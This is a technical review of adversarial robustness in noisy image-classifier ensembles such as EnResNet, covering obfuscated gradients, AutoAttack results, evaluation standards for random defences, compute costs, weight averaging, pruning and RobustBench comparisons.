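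Lao and colleagues attribute the gain to cancellation. If the perturbation affected the features of each shifted copy independently, averaging N copies would shrink its typical effect by a factor of √N, or seven for 49 copies. In a transformer under an adaptive attack, they found average correlations between these effects of 0.09 to 0.41, depending on the layer. By the variance formula for averaged networks in randomized smoothing, with a correlation of 0.36, as in the last block, 49 copies reduce the effect only to about 61% of its original size, and adding more copies could not bring it below 60%.

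## What stronger attacks leave of the gains

Many reported gains from noise come from tests in which the attacker may have followed poor gradients. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that such tests can mislead, since seven of the nine defences they examined had only hidden their gradients. Croce and Hein later tested En5ResNet20 with stronger attacks, and part of its gain disappeared.

### How noise hides a gradient

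Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can spoil gradients. It can include a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding. It can involve such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. It can also be random at test time, as noisy networks are, so that the gradient of a single draw is a poor guide to the average. In all three cases adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but a standard attack doesn't find them.

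One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in every layer. Its designers had tested it against an attack with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged each gradient over ten draws, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations of up to about 8/255. Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

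Adversarial training does not prevent this kind of mistake. Thermometer encoding, a non-random defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, had a reported robust accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training. A better attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against weak attacks and was not robust to a strong one. EnResNet could have the same problem, because its training attacks run on a noisy network.

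The checklist that parametric noise injection passed comes from the same 2018 paper. Its five warning signs are:

- one-step attacks do better than iterated ones
- black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks
- attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not cover every case. En5ResNet20 does not show the first sign, since the iterative attack IFGSM20 reduces its accuracy to 51.48%, compared with 58.92% under the single-step FGSM. Popovic and colleagues later showed that some noisy networks were less robust than plain ones, even though those networks also lacked the first sign.

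### AutoAttack against En5ResNet20

Croce and Hein tested En5ResNet20 in 2020. They ran 100 steps of each gradient attack and averaged every gradient over 20 draws, which makes 2,000 gradient computations per image. Wang and colleagues had used 20 steps and five draws, or 100 computations. Croce and Hein then measured accuracy on the altered version of each image that had fooled the network most often in five runs.

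The table compares the results with those of the other random defences tested at 8/255 and with those of standard adversarial training. ME-Net reconstructs each image before classifying it. JEM is an energy-based classifier that adds noise to the image and then refines it in 0, 1 or 10 steps.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
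| En5ResNet20 | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% | 5.9 |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| ME-Net | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% | 22.6 |
| JEM, 10 steps | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% | 37.7 |
| JEM, 1 step | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% | 33.6 |
| JEM, 0 steps | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% | 13.4 |
| Standard adversarial training, not random | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |

En5ResNet20 lost far less robust accuracy under stronger attacks than the other random defences. It lost nearly twice as much as standard adversarial training, but several other adversarially trained networks without noise lost four to six points in the same evaluation, and a few lost far more. Hidden gradients therefore cannot account for most of En5ResNet20's robust accuracy, but they could account for much of its lead over a plain network, which was only 5.45 points before the stronger attacks.

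The stronger of the two gradient attacks left En5ResNet20 with 48.81% accuracy, 2.7 points below the reported figure, and left the standard network 2.3 points below its reported figure. Combining all the attacks, so that an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every one, lowers the standard network's accuracy by another 0.7 points and En5ResNet20's by another 3.3. Different attacks therefore succeeded on different images against the noisy ensemble. One likely reason is that noisy gradients lead each run to a somewhat different perturbation. Croce and Hein ran each gradient attack only once here, so if this explanation is right, further restarts would find more adversarial examples.

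They also tested random defences less strongly than ordinary networks, leaving out FAB and using the untargeted version of the score-ratio loss. On the standard network, targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered accuracy from 46.03% to 44.28%. The 45.56% for En5ResNet20 may therefore still be somewhat too high.

Croce and Hein did not test a plain ResNet20 trained by the same recipe, so their results do not show how much of the ensemble's advantage survives. Their 45.56% for En5ResNet20 is not comparable with the 46.03% that Wang and colleagues reported for a plain ResNet20, because the plain network faced only IFGSM20. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, many adversarially trained networks without noise scored 2.5 to 4.7 points lower than originally reported. If a plain ResNet20 did too, its accuracy would be between 41.3% and 43.5%, and En5ResNet20 would lead by two to four points instead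 of 5.45. This is a rough estimate that could be off by a point or more, because the drops depend partly on how thorough each original test was.

For parametric noise injection, Popovic and colleagues did run the missing control, a network without noise under the same attack, and the gain turned into a loss. EnResNet's original tests already averaged over five draws, so its gain should shrink less, but a gain of a few points still needs to be checked against such a control.

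### Why Square Attack barely worked

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, left En5ResNet20 with 78.61% accuracy, less than four points below its clean accuracy. It reduced the standard adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.14% to 53.10%.

Square Attack changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the network's loss moves in the attacker's favour. Noise makes this comparison unreliable. Suppose that a change lowers the true class's lead by 0.01 on average, and that the lead varies between noise draws with a standard deviation of 0.2. Croce and Hein averaged over 20 runs of the network, which leaves a standard error of 0.045 in each average and 0.063 in the difference between two averages. The attack would then keep the helpful change 56% of the time and an equally harmful one 44% of the time, so it would make little progress. Because each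 comparison took 20 runs, Croce and Hein also cut the search from 5,000 steps to 1,000.

NAttack also uses no gradients, but it combines the results of many random changes before each move, so much of the noise cancels out. Dinh and colleagues used it to reduce the accuracy of their En5ResNet20 to 50.21%. The 78.61% accuracy under Square Attack therefore reflects the weakness of that attack rather than the strength of the ensemble.

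This makes one warning sign of hidden gradients less reliable. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes low accuracy under black-box attacks together with high accuracy under white-box attacks as a strong indication of hidden gradients. But a noisy network can hide its gradients without showing this pattern, because the noise also disrupts the black-box attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that randomness takes away one of the evaluator's tools.

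### Attacking one set of draws and facing another

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse what happens when an attacker computes a change on one set of draws and the network classifies the result with another. Let m be the true class's lead over a rival class on the second set, and g the length of that lead's gradient. Let α be the angle between the direction that would lower this lead fastest and the direction the attacker chose. If the class scores are linear in the image, an l2 change of length r fails if and only if, for every rival class,

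r < m / (g · cos α)

or α is at least 90 degrees. With a lead of 1 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aimed attack needs a change of length 0.5. If the aim is off by 60 degrees, it needs a length of 1. Beyond 90 degrees no change in that direction can succeed, because it no longer lowers the lead.

The attacker can improve the aim by sampling more draws. Let μ be the average gradient and V the variance of the gradient across draws, summed over all pixel values. With K draws and many pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the attack and μ is about

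1 / √(1 + V/(K‖μ‖²))

For example, if V is four times ‖μ‖², the cosine is 0.45 with one draw, 0.75 with five, 0.91 with twenty and 0.98 with a hundred. A one-step l2 attack on the averaged classifier achieves these same fractions of the best possible effect. Going from five draws to twenty, as Croce and Hein did, can therefore make an attack noticeably stronger. Attacks with many steps are less sensitive to the number of draws, because errors in different steps partly cancel.

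As Däubener and Fischer stress, the angle does not shrink to zero even with unlimited attack draws, because the draws used for classification still vary. But their own calculation shows that the remaining angle does not protect the network on average. Noise in the classification draws turns the gradient away from the attack but also makes it longer. In the example above, a single classification draw has a gradient about 2.24 times as long as μ and a cosine of 0.45 with a perfectly aimed attack. The product is 1, the same as without noise. The attack still fails on some draws and succeeds on others by chance.

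In their experiments, attacks with more draws were stronger against every type of network, including with 100-step PGD. The linear condition predicted accuracy well for small changes to the image. They also proved a version of the condition for curved classifiers, but it guaranteed almost nothing for larger changes.

### More draws at test time

By the same calculation, averaging more draws for each prediction should not make a network more robust. More draws bring the gradient closer to μ, which reduces its length and its angle to the attack, and the two effects cancel. Däubener and Fischer tested this on networks with several kinds of noise and no adversarial training, using a one-step l2 attack that averaged over 100 draws. The attack length was 0.3 on CIFAR-10, which is about 1.4 levels per pixel value if spread evenly, and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

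| Network | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Robust, 1 draw | Robust, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout 0.3 | 92.08% | 92.74% | 42.64% | 42.82% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout 0.6 | 92.68% | 93.69% | 47.18% | 47.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, image noise, variance 0.05 | 86.98% | 88.63% | 36.15% | 35.91% |
| Fashion-MNIST, image noise, variance 0.1 | 85.76% | 88.27% | 40.63% | 39.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bayesian network | 83.03% | 85.21% | 35.76% | 36.50% |
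| Fashion-MNIST, infinite mixture | 79.15% | 85.72% | 44.67% | 47.96% |

The CIFAR-10 networks are wide ResNets that keep dropout on at test time. With a dropout rate of 0.6, going from one draw to a hundred adds a point of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy at 47%. Going from one draw to five changes clean accuracy by +0.83 points and robust accuracy by −0.18, close to the +0.78 and +0.14 that Wang and colleagues found for one noisy ResNet20.

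The exception is the infinite mixture, a network with random weights like the Bayesian one but trained with a different objective. Its robust accuracy rises by 3.3 points, mostly from the first five draws. Däubener and Fischer write that the number of test-time draws did not affect robustness and do not discuss this result. The mixture probably gains more because its draws disagree more. The probability it gives the correct class has a standard deviation of 0.047 across draws, compared with 0.019 for the Bayesian network, and its clean accuracy also gains the most from averaging. A single draw makes many mistakes unrelated to the attack, and averaging corrects some of them on attacked images too.

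In each pair of similar networks in the table, the one with more noise had higher robust accuracy. The attacker averaged over 100 noise draws, so a poorly estimated attack direction is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Noise also changes the weights during training, as the regularisation argument predicts, and the noisier networks had slightly shorter average gradients.

### Trying again

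An attacker who can query a noisy network repeatedly can submit the same image until the network misclassifies it. If the network misclassifies an image with probability 10% on each query, the probability of at least one error in 20 independent queries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The attacker needs no gradients and does not have to change the image. Repeating a query does not help against a network with fixed noise, because the output stays the same.

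Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the network is right with probability p on each query, it is right on all N queries with probability pᴺ. Averaged over images, pᴺ cannot exceed the accuracy of the same network with its noise fixed at a random draw, though the fixed network may do worse on a particular image.

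A test of randomized smoothing used the classifications of 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, with groups of n copies voting on the label. The version with fresh noise was less robust to repeated queries than the version with fixed noise for every n tested, including 100.

Larger votes help on clear cases. If each noisy copy is wrong 30% of the time, a vote of five is wrong 16% of the time, and 20 queries have a 97% chance of producing at least one error. A vote of 100 is practically never wrong. But an attack moves images towards the border, where each copy is wrong almost half the time. If each copy is wrong 48% of the time, even a vote of 100 is wrong about three times in ten, and 20 queries are almost certain to produce at least one error.

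En5ResNet20 averages only five draws, and the results of Croce and Hein allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy it loses when an attacker repeats a query. Its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.20 points between runs, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. The variance of the number of correct answers is therefore about 400. If the noise is independent between images, this variance equals the sum of p(1 − p) over all images, where p is the probability that the ensemble classifies an image correctly. That sum is also the expected number of images that the ensemble gets right on one query and wrong on the next. A second attempt with the same altered images would therefore lower robust accuracy by about four points, from 45.6% to 41.6%. For unaltered images the standard deviation was 0.14 points, so a second query would lower accuracy by about two points. A standard deviation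 from five runs is imprecise, and the true losses could easily be half or twice as large. Still, four points is as large as the ensemble's likely remaining lead over a plain ResNet20, which loses nothing when an attacker repeats a query.

### Does the randomness itself protect?

Lucas and colleagues isolated the effect of randomness in a defence by fixing the random seed, so that the defence used the same noise for every prediction. They then attacked the random and fixed-noise versions with PGD. For randomized smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input. Fixing the noise invalidates the robustness certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor the attack to it, but in practice this did not help.

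Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from "self-ensembling", the averaging over nearby points. The experiment shows that keeping the noise secret adds little. It is weaker evidence that averaging causes the robustness, because training on noisy images could also explain why both versions are robust. In Däubener and Fischer's table, the networks with image noise were no more robust with 100 draws than with one.

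The result for a third defence, DiffPure, was less clear. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. Under the gradient attack from AutoAttack, it had 67% robust accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Cycling through three patterns also gave 88%. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the robustness comes from the removal of noise, which involves no randomness after the first step. Accuracy may have risen from 67% to 88% because it really is harder to find one change that works for three patterns, or because the attack failed to combine three different gradients. An attack that averaged over all three patterns at every step could show which explanation is right.

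Many random defences are not random enough to stop even an ordinary attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, this time using a single draw per step. The attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of the images, though three of the five used smaller steps than before. Small steps let the attack average over draws as it goes, because no single misleading gradient moves the image far. EOT worked better for the same total number of draws when the noise was stronger. Against randomized smoothing on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, an attack aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws and 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw.

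Gao and colleagues also argue that a defence which randomly transforms its input protects the network less as the network learns to ignore the transformation. They illustrate this with two equally common classes of points on a line, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. The best classifier checks the sign of the point. The defence adds noise with mean 1, and retraining then moves the boundary by 1 to compensate. The table shows the results for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack budget of 0.5.

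| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained, one draw | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, vote of many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. By that measure, noise helps, retraining removes some of the benefit, and voting removes the rest. By ordinary robust accuracy, noise never helps. It causes errors before the attack, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attack to overturn.

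They found the same trade-off on real photographs, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet and a network protected by up to six random transformations in a row. Fine-tuning the network on transformed pictures raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attacks then succeeded almost every time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from other broken defences that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps.

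This argument does not carry over directly to EnResNet. In the example, the boundary is a single point, and averaging over symmetric noise leaves it in place, but a deep network's boundary is curved, so averaging can move it. EnResNet also trains on attacked images, which gives it robustness that does not depend on the noise. The example does fit one noisy network averaged over several draws, where averaging restores clean accuracy but barely improves accuracy under attack.

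### What a fair test must report

A test of a random classifier has to state whether it scores single predictions, repeated predictions or an average over many draws. Suppose a noisy network classifies an altered image correctly with probability 0.3 on each query. With one query per image, this image adds 0.3 to the expected number of correct answers. If an attack must succeed on all ten of ten queries, the rule Athalye and colleagues used to be generous to the defence, the image counts as robust with probability 97%. If one error in ten is enough, it almost never counts as robust. A vote over many draws also misclassifies it. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that the fair target is the averaged classifier, approximated closely with enough draws before an attack is declared successful, and notes that evaluations typically use about 10 to 30. That standard is right for a system that averages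 many draws. En5ResNet20 makes each prediction from one draw per member, so its tests should use the same number and also report accuracy after repeated queries.

The attack should average over increasing numbers of draws until accuracy stops falling, and the report should give the full curve of accuracy against draws, along with the number and size of the steps. For En5ResNet20, the curve has two points, at five and twenty draws, from attacks that also differ in other ways. Athalye and colleagues add that a defence doesn't gain robustness just by making attacks slower, so a limit on the attacker's computing time is not a valid part of the threat model. They also recommend running several attacks and counting the worst result for each image. This matters especially for En5ResNet20, where combining attacks lowered accuracy by 3.3 points more than the best single attack did.

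Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a version with fixed noise as well. With its noise fixed, En5ResNet20 becomes an ordinary average of five networks with exact gradients, and AutoAttack can run in full, including FAB and the targeted losses. If this version were about as robust as the random one, hidden gradients could not explain much of the result. Fixed noise also allows a grid search, which needs no gradients. Lucas and colleagues try every point on a grid spanning between one and six directions around an image, and compare the outcome with PGD in the same directions. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable and the grid search found 98%. On a network with a defence known to hide gradients, PGD found 63% and the grid search found 95%.

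Finally, the same attacks have to be run on networks without noise, as Popovic and colleagues did. For EnResNet, that means running AutoAttack on two controls, a single plain ResNet20 and five plain ResNet20s trained together.

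## Costs, and what a single adversarially trained network achieves

A noisy ensemble needs more computation, storage or both, and a designer could use the same resources for one larger network without noise. Wang and colleagues published enough results to compare the two options for small networks. For large networks, a public leaderboard lists the results that single networks have achieved since 2019.

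### The cost of a prediction

En5ResNet20 stores 5 × 0.27 = 1.35 million weights and runs five networks for every prediction. Averaging ten draws of one noisy ResNet20 stores 0.27 million weights but needs ten runs. The layer sizes of the usual ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 imply about 41 million multiplications per image per run.

| Classifier | Weights | Runs per prediction | Multiplications per prediction |
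|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.27 million | 1 | 41 million |
| One noisy ResNet20, ten draws | 0.27 million | 10 | 406 million |
| En2ResNet20 | 0.54 million | 2 | 81 million |
| ResNet44 | 0.66 million | 1 | 97 million |
| En5ResNet20 | 1.35 million | 5 | 203 million |
| ResNet110 | 1.7 million | 1 | 253 million |

The noise adds little computation, since a run needs only about 86,000 random numbers. The five members of En5ResNet20 can run in parallel on a chip with spare capacity, while the layers of a ResNet110 have to run one after another, so En5ResNet20 may finish sooner than its total computation suggests.

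Ten draws of one network are a worse tradeoff than En5ResNet20. They take twice the computation and save about 4 megabytes of weights, and extra draws from the same weights hardly improved EnResNet's robust accuracy.

### The cost of training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure the compute used in adversarial training in forward passes (single runs of the network). An ordinary weight update takes about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Each attack step takes two, because its backward pass computes gradients for the image but not for the weights. Their own recipe, which has ten attack steps and a more elaborate loss, takes 27, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

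EnResNet's training uses a simpler loss, so by the same count each update takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 passes per member. En5ResNet20 therefore needs 115 passes of a ResNet20 for every training image, 38 times as many as training one ResNet20 without attacks. A plain ResNet110 would need the equivalent of about 143.

These figures are based on a single noise draw per attack step during training, as the published algorithm implies. If noise weakens the training attacks, a remedy is to average each gradient over several draws. Using five draws would raise the number of passes per member from 23 to 103.

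Memory limits joint training more than computation does. To compute gradients, the training program has to keep every layer's intermediate values for every image in the batch. The convolutions in one ResNet20 produce about 188,000 numbers per image, so a batch of 128 images produces roughly 90 times as many numbers as the network has weights. Training five members jointly takes five times that space. Because Wang and colleagues had a single graphics card, they also combined networks trained one at a time. Memory is not a problem at test time, because the program can process one image at a time and discard each layer's values after use.

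### Noisy ensembles against single networks of similar size

The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the small noisy ensembles with that of single networks of similar size. WRN-14-2 is a shallow network with twice the usual number of channels.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean | IFGSM20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En2ResNet20 | 0.54 million | 80.34% | 50.06% | 66.47% |
| ResNet44 | 0.66 million | 78.89% | 48.85% | 61.33% |
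| WRN-14-2 | 0.69 million | 78.37% | 48.85% | 60.30% |
| En1ResNet44 | 0.66 million | 82.03% | 51.83% | 66.00% |
| En5ResNet20 | 1.35 million | 82.52% | 51.48% | 67.73% |
| ResNet110 | 1.7 million | 82.19% | 52.02% | 62.92% |

En2ResNet20 beats both plain networks of similar size on every measure, though it is smaller than either. Its lead under IFGSM20 is only 1.21 points and may be smaller. Dinh and colleagues compared it with a plain ResNet38, which has 0.56 million weights and takes nearly the same amount of computation, and found a lead under IFGSM20 of 0.21 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The lead in clean accuracy held up better, at 2.31 points. On CIFAR-100, En2ResNet20 led ResNet44 by 0.30 points on clean images and 0.44 under IFGSM20.

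The order reverses for the larger pair. ResNet110 has about a quarter more weights than En5ResNet20 and scores half a point higher under IFGSM20, while the two are nearly equal on clean images. En5ResNet20 leads by 4.81 points under Carlini-Wagner, but that attack overstates the effectiveness of noise. IFGSM20 is the more reliable test here, though it probably also overstates the ensemble's robustness because it can only estimate the ensemble's gradients.

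Wang and colleagues concluded that an ensemble defends better than a deeper network of the same size. However, all of these comparisons are between noisy ensembles and networks without noise, so they cannot separate the benefit of the ensemble from that of the noise. The paper's results for En1ResNet44, a single noisy network run once, allow a fairer comparison. This network has slightly more weights than En2ResNet20 and beats it by 1.69 points on clean images and 1.77 under IFGSM20. It roughly matches En5ResNet20 on both measures with half the weights and half the computation.

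The attack used fewer noise draws against En1ResNet44 than against the ensembles, so the single network's robust accuracy may be more inflated than theirs. Its advantage over En2ResNet20 in clean accuracy does not depend on any attack. On this evidence, if a designer has already decided to use noise, deepening the single network works better than adding a second.

### The comparison with TRADES

For their largest network, Wang and colleagues chose TRADES as the opponent, which they considered the best defence of the time. TRADES splits the loss of adversarial training in two:

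L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image x. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to penalise any difference between the outputs for x and for its attacked copy x′. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger β usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

Under IFGSM20, the noisy WideResNet34-10 had 56.60% accuracy and the TRADES network with the same architecture had 56.61%. On clean images, the noisy network had 86.19% accuracy and the TRADES network had 84.92%. The two networks differ in both loss and noise, so either could account for the 1.27-point difference.

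Changing β alone could also produce a lead of that size. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained one architecture with several values of β. Lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 95.21% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.22%. Their network and training data were very different, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but one TRADES network trained at one value of β is a limited baseline.

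The missing control is a plain WideResNet34-10 trained like the noisy one. The nearest substitute is a 2020 entry on RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy any known attack has found. That network was trained with ordinary adversarial training, keeping the weights from the best point of the run instead of the last, much as Wang and colleagues did. It has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% robust accuracy for the TRADES network, but it is twice as wide. Ordinary adversarial training with well-chosen stopping can therefore roughly match TRADES without noise, so the noisy network's tie with TRADES is weak evidence that the noise helps.

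### Averaging the weights instead of the outputs

A designer can get some of the benefit of an ensemble without paying for it at test time, by averaging weights during training. The program keeps a second copy w̄ of the weights and, after each update of the real weights w, moves the copy slightly towards them:

w̄ ← τ · w̄ + (1 − τ) · w

Bartoldson and colleagues use τ = 0.995, so each update contributes half a percent to the averaged weights w̄, which reflect roughly the last 200 updates. Averaging requires storing one extra copy of the weights during training and doing a little more arithmetic. The finished classifier uses the weights w̄, makes each prediction in a single run, and has exact gradients.

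Weight averaging can substitute for an ensemble because the averaged weight sets lie close together. If the network's output were linear in its weights, the output at the average weights would equal the average of the outputs. This is nearly true over a short stretch of training, and the error grows only with the square of the distance between the weight sets.

Averaging weights fails for the members of En5ResNet20, which start from different random weights. Suppose network A has two hidden units, one that detects an ear and adds 1 to the "cat" score, and one that detects a wheel and subtracts 1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives the same answers. Averaging the two networks' weights produces two units that each respond half to ears and half to wheels. Both units add (1 − 1)/2 = 0 to the score, so the merged network gives every image the same score.

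Two RobustBench entries from the same 2021 paper share an architecture and, according to the listing, differ in whether they use weight averaging. The network with weight averaging has 91.23% clean and 62.54% robust accuracy, and the one without it has 90.56% and 61.56%. The 0.98-point gain in robust accuracy is uncertain because it comes from a single pair of networks, but it is about as large as the gain from adding a second noisy ResNet20 under IFGSM20. It was also measured with AutoAttack on a fixed network, so random gradients can't have affected it.

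Weight averaging has since become a routine part of the best recipes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) improves fast adversarial training, which attacks each training image with one step instead of ten. By the count above, this reduces an update from 23 passes to about five, but training can suddenly collapse and leave a network with no resistance to stronger attacks. The paper adds a safeguard against this, and in four runs without a collapse its ResNet18s averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. The only better figure in the comparison came from PGD-AT-WA, a multi-step method that takes several times as much computation to train. It apparently includes weight averaging, which may explain its higher figure.

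### Pruning the ensemble

Another way to reduce the resources an ensemble needs is to remove most of its weights. This is harder after adversarial training, which leaves fewer weights near zero. Dinh and colleagues found that 3.64% of an adversarially trained ResNet20's weights were below 0.001 in magnitude, compared with 8.66% after ordinary training.

Their method prunes during training. Alongside the weights w it keeps a second set u, and it lowers

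loss(w) + λ · (number of non-zero entries in u) + ½β · ‖w − u‖²

For a given w, the best u is w with every weight of absolute value √(2λ/β) or less set to zero. With λ = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is 0.002 for β = 0.5 and 0.014 for β = 0.01. The last term then pulls the small weights towards zero, and the program replaces w with u after every pass through the data.

| Network | β | Weights removed | Weights left | Clean | IFGSM20 |
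|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | not pruned | 0% | 0.27 million | 76.07% | 47.25% |
| ResNet20 | 0.1 | 56.88% | 0.12 million | 73.45% | 45.79% |
| ResNet20 | 0.01 | 80.91% | 0.05 million | 70.26% | 43.79% |
| En2ResNet20 | not pruned | 0% | 0.54 million | 80.34% | 50.02% |
| En2ResNet20 | 0.1 | 70.55% | 0.16 million | 77.78% | 49.26% |
| En2ResNet20 | 0.01 | 89.86% | 0.05 million | 72.81% | 46.62% |

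Pruning a noisy ensemble works well as a way to save storage. With β = 0.1, the noisy pair keeps 0.16 million weights, fewer than one unpruned ResNet20, yet it is 1.71 points more accurate on clean images and 2.01 points more accurate under IFGSM20. With β = 0.01, the pair and the single network are about equally small, and the pair is more accurate by over two points on both measures.

Scattered zeros do not save much time, because ordinary chips multiply by zero as slowly as by any other number. Removing whole channels does save time, and Dinh and colleagues tested that too. Their main result is that a pruned noisy ensemble, En5ResNet20, has at least double the channel sparsity of a pruned, adversarially trained ResNet20, with 8.69 points more clean accuracy and 5.42 points more under IFGSM20. The ensemble lost 53% of its channels and the single network 25%, but the ensemble started with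 five times as many, so it still has about three times as many.

Comparing En2ResNet20, the noisy pair, with ResNet38 is more informative because they are equal in size. The same settings removed 41% of En2ResNet20's channels but only 18% of ResNet38's. This left the pair with about 29% fewer channels than the single network and similar accuracy, 0.36 points higher on clean images and 0.23 higher under IFGSM20. The test did not include a single noisy network, so the saving could come from the noise rather than from having two members.

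### The best single networks in 2026

The networks at the top of RobustBench are far larger than any in the EnResNet experiments. The table shows selected leaderboard entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure from any known attack, and the last column gives the number of artificial training images.

| Classifier | Clean | Robust | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
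| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 300 million |
| WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% | 300 million |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million |
| ResNet-18 (2022) | 85.71% | 52.48% | none |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | none |

MeanSparse is an operation added to an already trained network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names a network with MeanSparse the most robust model, with a score of 75.28% under the standard AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the added operation lowered its score to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

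The highest figure without such a correction is not on the leaderboard. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images for a single vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, from February 2026, uses the same kind of training data, adds the internal features of an image generator as a training signal, and reports further gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

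En5ResNet20, at 45.56% under AutoAttack, is almost 30 points behind. A WideResNet-70-16 takes about 190 times as much computation per prediction as En5ResNet20. Training En5ResNet20 for 200 passes through the data takes a little under 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, while Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ for their best network. A ResNet-18 is a closer match, with under three times the computation of En5ResNet20 per prediction, though it has about eight times the weights. It has reached 52.48% without extra images.

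### What size and data contributed

RobustBench includes four networks of different sizes from one 2021 paper, all trained with a million synthetic images. Robust accuracy rises with size, from 56.66% for a ResNet-18 to 60.73% for a WideResNet-28-10, 64.20% for a WideResNet-70-16 and 64.58% for a WideResNet-106-16. The WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many weights as the WideResNet-28-10 and gains 3.5 percentage points. The WideResNet-106-16 has 50% more weights than the WideResNet-70-16 and gains only 0.4 points.

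Extra training images have helped more. In a 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% accuracy under attack with the standard 50,000 training photographs and 65.87% with additional ones. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and synthetic images while keeping the network and the length of training the same. With only real photographs, their smaller transformer had 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 77.16% on clean images. With nine tenths of the training images synthetic, it had 73.77% and 94.40%. Both measures rose by about 17 points, and each prediction took the same amount of computation.

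EnResNet's best-supported benefit is higher clean accuracy after adversarial training, so the clean figure matters when judging it. En5ResNet20 gained 7.41 points over a plain ResNet20. Training on fresh data has since raised the clean accuracy of single networks by more than twice as much, though no experiment has shown whether a network as small as a ResNet20 would benefit equally.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured both effects together. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted the loss under attack with

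L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fit implies that, with good images, a designer should increase N and D at about the same rate. By that standard the 2023 record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same total computation, scored 71.59% against 70.69% for the older network's 267 million.

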